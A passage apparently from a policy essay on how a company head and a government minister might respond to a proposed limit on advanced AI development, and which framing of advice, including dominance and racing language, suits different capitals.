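The company head cannot comply with this by winning the race. He can invite the inspectors, press for a law that binds his competitors, and keep selling his existing models. The minister can ask his diplomats to propose the limit and ask his intelligence service how quickly it would detect cheating. He will probably keep a team ready to resume work, and his rival will assume he has done so.

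Nobody has tested these versions on ministers or company heads. The third seems best for Washington, where officials already talk about winning and leaving out dominance would protect no one. The second is safer in a capital where nobody has yet thought of AI as a way to rule the world. If the minister asks what would happen if the engineers succeeded, the adviser can still answer truthfully.
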